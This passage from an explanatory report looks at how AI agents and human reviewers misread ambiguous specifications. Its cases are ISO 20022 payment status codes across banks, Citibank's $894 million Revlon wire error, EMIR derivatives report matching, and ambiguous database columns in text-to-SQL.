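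So a shop could reasonably decide to ship at ACSC, depending partly on how much a wrong release would cost. The agent in the example never asked anyone to make that decision. It shipped because it thought the shop had the money. The instruction to wait until the payment "has settled" was as ambiguous as the code, and the agent saw no reason to ask because the two matched.

Rabobank also returns ACSC when a recurring payment has passed its end date or the customer has withdrawn it, so treating the code as proof of payment can be wrong. If the shop also sold a monthly box of spare parts and a customer cancelled the recurring payment, the status would become ACSC and the agent would send another box. Rabobank's documentation states this rule, but an agent that already knows the usual meaning of ACSC has little reason to look it up.

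### Waiting for an ACCC that never comes

A more cautious shop might tell its agent to release goods only at ACCC. This is safer in one respect, because ACCC concerns the shop's account, but many successful payments never receive that status.

Rabobank uses ACCC only for instant payments. In the UAE, instant payments between banks never reach that status. The country's instant payment system, Aani, does not notify the payer's bank when the payee's bank has credited the account, so a successful payment ends at ACWP. Payments through the central bank's older transfer system, UAEFTS, end at ACCC. An agent that applied Rabobank's rule in the UAE would therefore expect ACCC for the wrong payments.

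| Payment | Last status if it succeeds |
|---|---|
| UK, payee's bank confirms the credit | ACCC |
| UK, payee's bank accepts but will credit later | ACWP |
| Rabobank, instant | ACCC |
| Rabobank, not instant | ACSC (the last success status it lists) |
| UAE, both accounts at the same bank | ACCC |
| UAE, through Aani | ACWP |
| UAE, through UAEFTS | ACCC |

The shop can't choose the payment route in the UAE. Nebras explains that the payer's bank tries Aani first and automatically falls back to UAEFTS if Aani can't reach the receiving bank. An agent waiting for ACCC would release some orders within moments and never release others. The held bicycle would stay in the warehouse although the customer had paid, or the agent would reach a time limit and ask the customer to pay again.

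Adding ACWP to the rule helps in the UAE but creates a problem in the UK. With Aani, ACWP is the normal result of a successful payment, and the shop may well have the money already. In the UK, it means that the receiving bank can't promise to credit the account within the usual two hours, sometimes because it is accepting the payment on behalf of a smaller bank, which may still reject and return it. Both countries' documentation lists ACWP as a terminal status, but the copy of ISO's list defines BLCK, the code for blocked funds, as applying to payments "previously reported with status 'ACWP'", so by that definition at least one status can follow ACWP.

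Companies that connect to many banks describe further gaps in status reporting. Token.io states that the final status "is not standardised across banks", so it converts each bank's codes separately into Token.io statuses. Volt's *Bank response codes* warns that some banks report nothing after an intermediate status, although they continue to process the payment. Yapily's *Payment status* notes that banks commonly report only whether they accepted the instruction when a payment is future-dated. A missing ACCC is therefore only weak evidence that a payment has failed.

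Reading more documentation may not settle the matter. Token.io's help page, *What are the ISO20022 statuses?*, limits ACCC to instant payments, but Token.io's developer documentation does not. The help page and Volt's list use almost the same sentence about instant payments as Rabobank. One bank's rule may have spread into what look like general definitions. If so, an agent that checked all three websites would find agreement and become more confident in a rule that does not hold in the UAE.

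### Why the payer's bank may not know

These differences arise partly because the payer's bank knows what it has done to the payer's account, but learns about the payee's account only if someone sends that information back. In the UAE, when both accounts are at the same bank, that bank sees both entries and reports ACCC. With Aani, the payer's bank receives no confirmation of the credit. With UAEFTS, it receives a debit confirmation from the central bank, which Nebras says "implicitly confirms" the credit because settlement is centralised.

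A bank can therefore also send ACCC on the basis of an inference. In *Change Request for the update of an External Code Set*, Neil Buchan of SWIFT requested a reason code, ACTS, to make such cases visible. ACTS means that the credit is complete according to the clearing system's rules. A bank can send it with ACCC when it is relying on the clearing system's confirmation of settlement. An agent that reads only the status would not know that the bank was relying on that confirmation.

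The history of the status message also helps explain the confusion. According to J.P. Morgan's *Change Request for the update of an External Code Set*, the designers of pain.002 in 2005 meant it to cover a payment only until the payer's bank had sent it to the clearing system. After that, the customer would follow the payment through clearing reports and bank statements. Banks later began to use pain.002 for the later stages too. J.P. Morgan found a gap between ACSC and ACCC and asked for a code, ACPD, to mark acceptance by the clearing system. It added that many tracking systems expect a different code at each stage, so they show the wrong status when a bank uses one code for two stages.

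The shop's own bank account is better evidence than any of these codes. ISO 20022 has separate messages for account entries, including camt.054, which notifies an account owner of a debit or credit. This is consistent with SWIFT's warning that ACSC is not financial information. If the agent can read the shop's account, it can look for €400 with the order's reference, and the last status the customer's bank reports no longer matters. But the agent then has to work out what each incoming payment is for, which is hard when a payment has come back.

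### When a returned payment looks like a new one

Sometimes the payee's bank accepts a payment, then finds it can't credit the account and returns the money. Open Banking notes that the payment status can't show this. The return appears only as an incoming credit on the payer's account, so the original payment can keep a successful status after the money has come back.

ISO 20022 has a dedicated message for returns, pacs.004. It also has a field for a unique end-to-end transaction reference (UETR), a long random identifier that stays with a payment from start to finish. Together, these let banks trace a return to the original payment.

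Some payment systems do not support pacs.004. *Fostering ISO 20022 Harmonisation* (2026), a report by the PIE task force of payment specialists from banks and payment systems, explains that a bank returning a payment through such a system sends an ordinary pacs.008, the message used for new payments, with a new UETR. This breaks the link to the original payment.

Singapore's large-value system handles returns this way. SWIFT's older message format had no equivalent of pacs.004, and Singapore moved to ISO 20022 by converting its existing messages one for one, so it kept the old practice in the new format. Chile converted its messages the same way and also has no pacs.004. Thailand doesn't currently use it, and Japan plans to introduce it in 2028.

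Suppose the agent also pays the shop's suppliers. It sends $5,000 to a supplier in Singapore whose account has closed, and the money comes back two days later as a new payment with a new reference. The agent sees one successful payment out and one unexplained payment in. It might mark the supplier's invoice as paid and credit the incoming $5,000 to a customer who owes that amount. The supplier would still be unpaid, and the books would no longer show the customer's debt.

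The agent could read each message correctly and still make this mistake, because neither message necessarily shows how the two payments are related. BIS notes that markets without pacs.004 may add local codes that identify a payment as a return. An agent with the list of those codes could catch the problem. Otherwise, it would have to notice that the amounts and dates are similar, and the amounts may differ if a bank deducted a fee.

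### The harmonisation requirements

The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), the committee behind the BIS report, is trying to reduce such differences. It published a set of requirements for cross-border payments in October 2023 and updated them in February 2026. There are twelve:

1. Use the right ISO 20022 message for each function, such as pacs.004 for returns.
2. Use ISO's external codes instead of local ones.
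3. Use a common character set.
4. Give times in a common format.
5. Include a UETR in every payment.
6. Show amounts, currency conversions and charges.
7. Include account identifiers where possible.
8. Identify banks in a standard way.
9. Identify companies and other entities in a standard way.
10. Identify people in a standard way.
11. Structure postal addresses.
12. Carry the customer's payment details, such as an invoice number, from end to end.

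The requirements are voluntary, with a target date of the end of 2027. In the CPMI's 2025 survey, about 13% of 80 real-time gross settlement (RTGS) systems, which settle large payments between banks one at a time, were already aligned with them. About 19% of 57 fast payment systems were too. Another 25% of the RTGS systems and 12% of the fast systems, approximately, planned to align, and over 40% of each group were considering it without firm plans.

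The February 2026 update also clarified what counts as alignment. A payment system doesn't have to introduce messages for a function that it doesn't offer and its market doesn't want. The common time format applies to the content of a message, not to the header that a bank and its local payment system exchange. A company's legal entity identifier, a standard international code, is an optional addition to its name and address.

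The PIE task force reports that such guidance led some systems to become "aligned". Canada's Lynx meets the first requirement because its market has no demand for messages that investigate problem payments. Fedwire in the United States meets it because it introduced those messages in July 2025. The rule is sensible, since a message that nobody would use wastes money. But "aligned" covers both systems that have a message and systems that don't, so an agent or a person can't infer from the word that a particular message is available.

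External codes remain one of the hardest areas. Many payment systems still use local codes, often for information that regulators want. The task force attributes this partly to different interpretations of the standard. The main international guidelines will not allow full use of external codes until an upgrade in November 2027, a month before the deadline.

Even full adoption would not solve the problem with ACSC. BIS argues that registered codes let everyone who handles a payment understand it unambiguously, and gives the example of PENS, which identifies a pension payment. This is convincing for PENS, because a pension payment means the same thing in every system. But ACSC is also a registered code, and Rabobank returns it for a recurring payment that the customer has withdrawn. The second requirement replaces local codes with shared ones, but it does much less to stop institutions from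 using a shared code in their own way.

The CPMI includes pacs.002, the status message banks send each other, among the messages it wants to harmonise, with data models for different statuses. That may make the codes more consistent across borders, but it would not directly change what a Dutch shop's agent receives from a bank's API after a domestic payment.

### What the parties agree between themselves

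ISO 20022 specifies how to write a status, which messages can carry it and where to find its definition, but banks and payment systems decide which statuses they send and which one comes last. ACSC, for example, carries a warning that its use depends on a bilateral agreement that the public definition doesn't contain.

Oracle's *ISO 20022 Payment Status Reports*, the documentation for a widely used accounting product, describes what such an agreement can cover. The document is about direct debits, where the payee's side collects the money, but these use the same pain.002 message. A company and its bank agree whether the bank will report at every stage or only one, and whether it will report accepted transactions, rejected ones or both. In Oracle's example, a bank accepts a batch of five direct debits and lists two as rejected, so the software treats the other three as successful.

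The meaning of a missing transaction depends on the agreement with the bank. If the bank reports only rejections, a transaction missing from the report has probably succeeded. If it reports only acceptances, a missing transaction may have failed or may still be pending. An agent with the complete ISO documentation and a valid report could not tell which reporting rule applied.

Oracle's software also treats ACSP as a success. It describes the code as acceptance by the clearing system and passes accepted direct debits to the general ledger. Rabobank warns that execution of its own payments "is not guaranteed" after ACSP. Both may be right for the payments they describe, but an agent that applied Oracle's reading to a Rabobank payment would treat the bicycle as paid for before the bank had debited the customer.

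The shop's finance team could prevent most of these errors by adding a few sentences to the description of `get_payment_status`. The sentences would need to list the last status to expect from each bank and payment route, explain that ACSC does not mean the shop has the money, and specify when to release goods. The team would need information from the banks to list the statuses. When to release goods is the shop's own decision, so the ISO documentation would not specify it.

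## Citibank's Revlon payment: three fields and three reviewers

On August 11, 2020, Citibank meant to send only about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but it sent about $894 million of its own money. An internal manual explained how to stop the bank's loan software from sending a loan's principal (the sum borrowed, without the interest) out of the bank, but three people approved a transaction that did not follow it. The trial judge, Jesse Furman, reconstructed the events in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021).

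### What the staff wanted to do

In 2016, Revlon borrowed $1.8 billion from a large group of lenders. Citibank administered the loan, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them to the lenders. In August 2020, five of the lenders were exchanging their shares of this loan for shares of another Revlon loan. In such an exchange, the borrower usually pays the interest owed so far but does not repay the principal in cash, because the old debt becomes new debt.

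Citibank therefore had to pay some interest, remove five lenders and keep the loan running for everyone else. Its loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to do this. The easiest and perhaps only way was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. That triggered interest payments to every lender, which Revlon had agreed to fund. The staff would divert the principal to a "wash account", an internal bookkeeping account, so that the money stayed inside the bank. Someone else would then rebuild the loan without the five lenders.

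The staff were using an operation that normally means "repay the loan" for a different purpose, and they depended on an override to cancel the repayment. Flexcube sent every payment out by wire unless someone suppressed this default, because the vast majority of its transactions were payments to third parties. If the override failed, the transaction would be a valid, well-formed repayment of the full loan, correct to the penny.

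### The three fields

To override the default, an employee ticked boxes in a menu and entered an account number beside each one. The manual's rule for keeping principal in the bank covered three fields:

| Field | What the manual required | What the employee did |
|---|---|---|
| FRONT | Wash account | Left it unticked |
| FUND | Wash account | Left it unticked |
| PRINCIPAL | Wash account | Set it to the wash account |

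The manual passage Furman quotes gives only this joint rule. It does not explain what FRONT and FUND each controlled, or why PRINCIPAL alone was not enough.

The label PRINCIPAL was accurate but misleading. Someone who wants to send the principal to the wash account, and finds a field called PRINCIPAL that accepts an account number, will naturally assume that filling in this field is enough. A meaningless name such as `FLD_07` might have been safer, because nobody could have used the field without looking it up.

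### What each reviewer saw

Citibank required three people to handle such a transaction. A "maker" entered it, a "checker" verified it and an "approver" gave final consent. The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, an Indian contractor, and the approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. All three believed setting PRINCIPAL was enough.

| Reviewer | What the reviewer saw or did | What the reviewer believed |
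|---|---|---|
| Maker | Set PRINCIPAL only, then e-mailed the checker that principal was going to the wash account | The principal would stay in the bank |
| Checker | Reviewed the entry and e-mailed the approver that principal was "set to Wash" | The same |
| Approver | Replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." | The same |
| Checker | Saw a warning that funds would leave the bank, and clicked "yes" | The warning referred to the interest |
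| Maker | Saw screenshots listing both the interest and $894 million of principal under "Amount Paid" | Flexcube had "paid" the principal to the wash account |

In their e-mails, the staff described the result they expected but not the settings meant to produce it. "Principal to wash" was a prediction based on one ticked box, but it read like a fact, and two people had stated it by the time the approver replied.

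In the refund example, a better approval request stated the agent's assumption about tax. Citibank's staff also stated their assumption, but it didn't help because the approver shared it. Stating an assumption helps only if a reader knows it is wrong or decides to check it.

The warning didn't help either. It read "Account used is Wire Account and Funds will be sent out of the bank" and gave no amount. Because the interest had to leave the bank in any case, the same warning would have appeared whether or not the override had worked. If it had included the total, the checker would have seen about $902 million instead of the expected $7.8 million.

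The screenshots showed the $894 million, but "paid" could mean a transfer to an internal account or to a lender. The maker sent the screenshots to the checker at 6:53 p.m., after the money had gone out.

### The same checker, with different evidence

At about nine the next morning, the checker began a routine comparison of the previous day's credits and debits and quickly found large discrepancies. The checker had clicked "yes" the evening before and still misunderstood the three fields, but the comparison showed where the money had gone regardless of how anyone read the field labels.

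Even then, the checker and approver didn't recognize the mistake at first. The checker wrote to the approver that the principal "was set to wash" and asked whether to involve the technology team. The approver told technical support that the boxes had been ticked appropriately, and warned colleagues that Flexcube was not working properly. The approver learned only later that day that FRONT and FUND should have been set too. They could tell from the discrepancy that something was wrong, but not which of their beliefs was mistaken. An agent could easily make the same mistake and report a server fault after misusing a field.

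That afternoon, Citibank began asking for the money back, and lenders holding about $500 million of it refused. In February 2021, Furman ruled that they could keep the money because it paid a debt Revlon owed and they had no notice of the mistake. The Second Circuit vacated that judgment in *Citibank v. Brigade* in September 2022, holding that the lenders had notice and were not yet entitled to repayment.

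Citibank could have found the error sooner from its own paperwork. At about 5:30 p.m. on August 11, it sent each lender a statement of the interest to expect. Shortly after the transfers, it generated confirmations of the amounts it had sent. For one lender, the statement listed $29,544.59 and the confirmation listed $3,411,436.99, about 115 times as much. Staff could have compared the two without any knowledge of Flexcube. Some derivatives regulators rely on a similar check, requiring both sides of a trade to report it independently.

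A later mistake at the same bank was also caught through evidence other than the transaction itself. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'* (Financial Times, 2025) reports that an employee used a rarely used back-up screen and did not delete the 15 zeros already in its amount field. A second employee, assigned to check the transaction, also missed the error. Fortune (2025) reported that a third employee caught it 90 minutes after it was posted, after noticing a problem with the bank's account balances. No money left the bank. In *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025), a Citigroup spokesperson credits the bank's "detective controls", meaning checks that look for errors after the fact.

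The 2024 case is weaker evidence about labels, because someone could overlook those zeros without misunderstanding a field. But in both cases, the user failed to undo a default, a reviewer missed the mistake, and a later check of accounts found it.

### Whether a language model would misread the label too

An agent using Flexcube through a tool would see the same three field names, and research on computer code suggests it might well read them the same way. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) examines cases where a program's names or comments contradict what the program does. It reports that models frequently followed the names and comments, both when predicting the program's output and when writing tests for it. Many of the tests avoided the point of conflict, so, like Citibank's warning, they could not reveal which reading was right.

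In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026), researchers kept one program's code but replaced its names with those from another program. The models' output moved partway towards what the borrowed names suggested.

Field names also affect which tools models choose. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, offered five models pairs of e-mail tools that were identical except for the name of one field. When the field was called `recipient_id` in one tool and `to` in the other, the models chose the `recipient_id` tool only 1–10% of the time. When `receiver` replaced `recipient_id`, they chose that tool 35–51% of the time, close to chance. The models probably avoided `recipient_id` because it suggests an internal identifier, not an e-mail address. The experiment did not test whether the models filled in the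 fields correctly, so it bears only indirectly on Flexcube.

### How much three approvals are worth

If each of the three reviewers misses one error in ten, and they miss errors independently, all three will miss the same error only once in a thousand. If they miss errors because they share a misreading, all three will miss one in ten, the same as a single reviewer.

Most groups of reviewers fall somewhere between these extremes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a standard formula to estimate how many independent reviewers a group is worth:

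n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of reviewers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For three reviewers, the formula gives 3 if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and 1 if they always err together (ρ = 1). We can't determine ρ for Citibank's staff from one incident, and they may have caught many of each other's typing errors. But all three misunderstood what PRINCIPAL did, so on that question they were effectively one reviewer.

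Using several AI models as reviewers does not remove the problem. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes contained about as much information as those of 1.4 independent judges. This figure does not predict how often the majority is right, which was 93.3% of the time here.

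It is unclear how much it helps to choose models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. But the developer hardly mattered among the newer frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested, where the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different developers and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models.

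Pairing a frontier model with a small open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07. But the small models were much less accurate, which limited the benefit of adding reviewers that make different mistakes. A mixed group of eleven reached the right majority decision 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three frontier models alone.

Models also tend to give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but the result is a reason to investigate a single model's disagreement before accepting the majority answer.

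None of these studies tested models on payment fields, but they suggest that a second agent's approval would provide less assurance than it seems to if that agent had the same tool description and was looking at the first agent's entry. The second agent would probably add more assurance if it received the goal and the manual, and worked out the settings before seeing the first agent's entry.

### When the manual holds the answer

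Citibank's manual stated the rule clearly and correctly, whereas the documentation in the SilentProbe tests gave no list of accepted terms, so the models that sent `human_resources` had followed what guidance there was. Of the four causes of a wrong reading, the Citibank case is closest to misreading correct documentation, although the staff may have relied on the label without consulting the manual that day.

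An instruction to ask when unsure would not have helped, because the maker, the checker and the approver each thought they knew what the field did. None of them had a reason to open the manual or ask anyone.

In his findings, Furman attributed the payment to human error. Forrester, a research and consulting firm, argues that this explanation is incomplete, because when three experienced employees expect the software to do one thing and it does another, a design defect caused their error. Forrester promotes research on workplace software design, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its argument is a good one. The reviewers' agreement did little to show that they had read the field correctly. It suggests more strongly that the label was easy to misread, though they could have picked up the belief from one another.

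The software could have enforced the rule by rejecting any transaction that set PRINCIPAL to the wash account but left out FRONT and FUND. JSON Schema can express this kind of rule with the keyword `dependentRequired`, which makes some fields compulsory when another is present. If there were sometimes a good reason to set PRINCIPAL alone, Flexcube could instead show the total about to leave the bank and require the checker to enter the expected total separately. The checker would have entered about $7.8 million, and the mismatch would have stopped the payment even if nobody knew what FRONT and FUND did.

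## Derivatives reporting: two firms describe the same trade

Citibank's three reviewers all checked the same entry and shared a misreading. Under European Union derivatives regulation, by contrast, two firms fill in the same form about the same trade, each from its own records, and a third company compares the answers. These comparisons offer a rare chance to measure how often two readers of one specification agree.

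A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. Since 2014, the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) has required firms to report their derivatives to trade repositories, companies that hold the data for regulators. If the regulation covers both parties to a trade, both must report it. In 2025, repositories received an average of 53 million new or updated reports a day, according to the *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator.

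### Pairing, then matching

Suppose a bank and an insurer agree on an interest-rate swap. The insurer will pay the bank a fixed 3% a year on €10 million, and the bank will pay the insurer a rate that moves with the market. The €10 million is the notional amount, which the parties use only to calculate the interest. By the end of the next working day, each firm reports the trade to a repository, and the two firms may use different repositories.

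The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 10 June 2022 sets out what happens next:

1. The repository validates the report. It rejects a report that breaks the schema or makes no logical sense, such as a change to a trade that nobody has reported.
2. It looks for the other party's report. If it has none, it sends the trade's identifier and the codes of the two parties to all the other repositories.
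3. If another repository has the report, the two repositories exchange the details. The reports are now paired.
4. The repositories compare the reports field by field. If every compared field matches, the trade counts as reconciled.
5. The firms receive a list of the fields that did not match, and the repositories try again the next working day.

Matching can catch errors that validation can't. If the insurer enters €1 million by mistake, its report is valid, but it doesn't match the bank's.

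Two values can match without being equal. Some examples, which combine the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2022) with a guide by a reporting company, Perrott's *When Do Validations Kick In For Certain EMIR Refit Fields?* (2026), are:

| Field | When the two values match |
|---|---|
| Notional currency, expiration date | They are identical |
| Direction (who buys and who sells) | They are opposite |
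| Delta (how far the derivative's price moves with the underlying price) | They agree to two decimal places after rounding |
| Valuation at market prices | Each is within 2.5% of their midpoint |

For two positive valuations a and b, the last rule amounts to:

|a − b| ≤ 5% × (a + b)/2

In Perrott's examples, valuations of $50 and $52 match, but $50 and $70 do not. In *Data elements to be compared during the reconciliation process*, ESMA had first proposed a much tighter limit of 0.05% from the midpoint and a one-hour tolerance for timestamps. Some tolerance is necessary because two firms with different systems rarely calculate exactly the same value. But a wide tolerance hides any difference of interpretation that changes the value by less than the limit.

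The delta rule shows how this can happen. Perrott writes that a delta of 0.449 is unacceptable and that the firm must round it to 0.45, although the same guide allows up to five decimal places in the field. A more natural reading is that firms may report 0.449 and the repository rounds both values before comparing them. If the bank followed one reading and the insurer the other, their reports would still match, so neither would learn that they had read the rule differently.

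### The published rates

The first official matching rate came from a freedom of information request. Only 40% of reported swaps were properly matched, according to *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net. Most later figures are for pairing, the easier step. S&P Global (2025) gives the trade-level rates for 2024, when a major revision of the reporting rules took effect, and ESMA gives the share of unpaired reports at the end of 2025.

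| Period | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First official figure, some time after January 2014 | Matched | 40% |
| Before the revision of April 2024 | Paired | Below 60% (estimate) |
| May 2024 | Paired | About 64% |
| End of 2024 | Paired | Nearly 80% |
| End of 2025 | Paired | About 88–90% |

The table's 40% and 90% figures aren't comparable, because a paired trade can still have many fields that don't match. ESMA defines a test for unmatched trades in its *Data quality dashboard for EMIR* (2025), but the EMIR charts in its May 2026 report do not include the result. The public figures therefore show that firms have become much better at identifying the same trade, but not whether they have become better at describing it in the same way.

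A low matching rate would not mean that firms disagree about most fields, either. One mismatch is enough to leave a trade unreconciled. If a trade uses 50 of the compared fields, and the firms agree on each field 99% of the time, the chance that all of them match is:

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

With 80 fields, it drops to 0.45. This assumes that mismatches are independent, though real ones probably cluster. It still shows why the rate can fall when regulators add fields, even if reporting gets no worse.

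S&P Global's *EMIR REFIT Reconcilable Fields & ESMA Data Quality Report* (2023) described an increase in the number of fields compared, from 53 to 149. The Commission's annex lists them in two stages, with 87 fields from April 2024 and another 61 from April 2026, for a total of 148. Mondaq's *Pairing and matching under EMIR Refit* counts 89 in the first stage. The counts may differ because the sources used different versions of the rules.

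By Perrott's count, 39 of the 61 fields added in the second stage must match exactly. This stage also brought valuations into the comparison for the first time under the revised rules. ESMA's latest figures are for 2025, before the second stage began.

### Administrative failures and differences of interpretation

Many pairing failures are unrelated to what a field means. Both parties must use the same unique transaction identifier (UTI), and their reports pair only if the identifiers match exactly. If the bank creates an identifier and the insurer doesn't receive it, the insurer may create another. The repositories then hold two otherwise correct reports of one trade that appear to describe different trades. Pairing also fails if one party reports late or not at all.

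In the early years, ESMA had no legal mandate to specify how repositories should compare the two firms' reports, so each repository chose its own tolerances and categories of fields. Their procedures and timing also differed. Some of the 60% of swaps that did not match may therefore reflect differences between repositories rather than between the firms' interpretations.

Valuations can differ because one is old. If the bank's figure is from Thursday and the insurer's is from Monday, both firms may have understood the field correctly. According to ESMA, outdated valuations fell from 25% of open derivatives in mid-2024 to below 5% in late 2025, but about 10% of derivatives still had no valuation. The 10% figure leaves out smaller non-financial companies, which do not have to report valuations, as ESMA's *Reconciliation of valuation* explains.

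Pairing and matching do not reliably separate differences of interpretation from simple mistakes. A firm may report each trade individually while its counterparty reports only the combined position. This may be a difference of interpretation, but it shows up as a missing report, and ESMA's dashboard lists the level of reporting among the problems behind missing counterpart reports. A mismatched notional amount, however, may be only a typing error.

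Repetition is a better clue because a firm that reads a field differently from its counterparty will produce the same kind of mismatch on every trade that uses the field, while typing errors are scattered. Inexperience doesn't fully explain the mismatches either. ESMA found that clearing houses and their members often report inconsistently, although it considers them sophisticated and says they should be well placed to report correctly.

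### Two fields that needed clarification

One of the fields added in April 2026 is "Identifier of the basket's constituents". Some derivatives depend on a custom basket of shares or bonds, and the parties must use this field to list the codes of instruments in it. ESMA's validation rules, as Perrott summarises them, call for only the instruments that trade on a trading venue. The field's name doesn't mention this restriction, so a firm could reasonably list all three instruments in a basket when only two of them trade on a venue.

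The other field is the execution timestamp of a position. A clearing house becomes the counterparty to both the buyer and the seller in a trade. Its members may combine many trades into one position and report the position. Suppose a member buys 100 contracts at 10:15 on Monday and another 50 at 14:40 on Tuesday. The resulting position of 150 contracts has no obvious execution time.

ESMA proposed to clarify how firms should fill in certain fields for positions, including the timestamps. EACH, the association of European clearing houses, asked ESMA to reconsider. Clearing houses had been leaving the execution timestamp blank and setting a separate clearing timestamp to 23:59:00, reasoning that a position is neither executed nor cleared. That is sensible, but so is the view that a position starts with its first trade.

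| Field | Possible reading | Value in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Basket constituents | Every instrument in the basket | Three codes |
| Basket constituents | Only instruments that trade on a venue | Two codes |
| Execution timestamp | A position is never executed | Blank |
| Execution timestamp | The time of the first trade | Monday, 10:15 |
| Execution timestamp | The time of the latest trade | Tuesday, 14:40 |

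A one-hour tolerance would not help with the timestamps, because it only allows for slight differences between clocks and systems, and here the firms are recording the times of different events or a time that matches no event.

EACH also wanted to leave the "event type" of a position blank. At one clearing house, more than 90% of positions had no reportable event on a given day, so there was nothing to enter. Repositories don't compare this field, so two firms could fill it in differently for years without being flagged for a mismatch. They don't compare free text either, because two people who agree will rarely use the same words.

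### What a mismatch reveals

Comparing the two firms' reports can reveal a mismatch even when nobody knows the correct value, which makes it useful for ambiguous fields. But a mismatch doesn't show which firm made the error. ESMA notes that for some discrepancies it can't assign the error to one party in advance, so regulators may have to contact both. In ESMA's latest round of follow-up, national regulators were asked to contact 86 firms about 228 reporting issues of all kinds. A year later, the number of misreported derivatives had at least halved for 149 of those issues.

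Comparing reports across many firms can help locate the error. If one bank's reports conflict with those of all its counterparties, the bank has probably made a mistake. If firms across the market fill in one field in two different ways, the specification is probably ambiguous, and correcting individual firms will not help the next one that reads it.

Matching reports are harder to interpret, because both firms can enter the same uninformative or incorrect value. If a clearing house and its member both follow the convention of entering 23:59:00, their timestamps match to the second even though nothing happened at that time. If both firms had listed all three instruments in the basket, their reports could also have matched, and both would have broken ESMA's rule.

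The two reports may not be independent, either. ESMA points out that other firms rely on clearing houses and their members for identifiers and valuations. If a firm copies a valuation, the two reports will match on it even if it is wrong. EMIR also lets a firm delegate its reporting, and if one party prepares both reports, a match shows only that this party reported the trade consistently.

When firms are under pressure to make their reports match, they can remove the evidence of an ambiguity. In *EMIR Reconciliation Reports* (2025), Luxembourg's regulator, the CSSF, reminded firms that they must take account of reconciliation failures. Often the easiest way to clear a failure is to adopt the other party's value. ESMA's *Interim Report On the Call for Evidence* (2026) reports that, according to some respondents to a consultation, firms sometimes agree on a value only after a mismatch, and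 the correction does not necessarily reflect the economic reality. The repository then records a match, but the wording that caused the disagreement stays the same.

Many firms in that consultation wanted relief from two-sided reporting because of its cost. Most of those who called it essential for data quality were public authorities, which use the data but do not pay to produce the reports. ESMA has since proposed delegated reporting, and *Lifeline keeps Europe's hopes afloat for single-sided reporting* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the industry may yet get a single-sided system. A single report would be cheaper and never conflict with another, but regulators would lose a way to find fields that firms interpret differently.

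A company could run the same test on its own tool descriptions. It could give two agents the description of `issue_refund` and the invoice for €100 plus 19% tax, and have each fill in `amount` without seeing the other's answer. If one enters 119 and the other 100, the company knows it needs to fix the description before refunding anyone. If both enter 119, the field may be clear, or both models may have made the same assumption about tax. The company would still need to check what the server does with the number.

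## Company databases: columns and metrics whose names mislead

An employee who asks an agent for last quarter's revenue gets one number, with no second firm's report to check it against.

Companies keep much of this data in relational databases, which store it in tables with named columns. Programs retrieve the data with queries written in a language called SQL, and text-to-SQL is the task of turning an ordinary question into such a query. The database rejects a query with a syntax error or a misspelt column name, but it runs any valid query. If the employee wanted revenue after refunds and the query adds up sales before refunds, the database returns the larger total without an error.

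### Questions with more than one correct query

Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *ABISS*, a text-to-SQL benchmark, give a formal definition of an ambiguous question. Let q be the question, D the database, and K any other knowledge available, such as a company glossary. The function f(q, D, K) returns all the non-equivalent queries that correctly answer the question. The question is ambiguous if there are at least two:

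|f(q, D, K)| ≥ 2

If there are none, the question is unanswerable.

In one example, a university database has a `personal_email` and an `institutional_email` for each student, so two different queries could correctly answer a request for the email addresses of everyone on a course. A rule in the background knowledge K that "email" means the institutional address would leave only one correct query. But more knowledge can create ambiguity, for instance if two policy documents define "student performance" differently.

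Two queries are non-equivalent if they return different results in some possible state of the database. If every student had entered the same address twice, both queries would return the same list now, but the question would still be ambiguous because a student could later change one address. This test is stricter than asking whether the two readings currently lead to different actions.

The definition is less helpful for deciding which readings to count. Someone has to judge whether a query "correctly answers" the question, and a reading that few users intend gets the same weight as the obvious one. Sullutrone and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of the definition to future work.

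### Two columns named "points"

A motor-racing database in BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark, has two columns named `points`. The one in the `results` table holds the points a driver scored in each race. The one in the `driverStandings` table holds the driver's running total. Suppose a driver scores 25, 18 and 25 in the first three races:

| | `results.points` | `driverStandings.points` |
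|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 25 | 25 |
| Race 2 | 18 | 43 |
| Race 3 | 25 | 68 |
| Sum of the column | 68 | 136 |

The driver has 68 points. A query that adds up the standings column returns 136, because it counts the first race three times and the second race twice.

Someone who knows that a win is worth 25 points would see that 136 is impossible after three races. But the benchmark's question is which driver has the most points, so the user may see only a name. The name can be wrong too, because this sum counts early races more than late ones. A driver who scored 18, 12 and 12 points (42 in all) would get 90 and rank above a driver who scored 8, 25 and 10 (43 in all) and would get 84.

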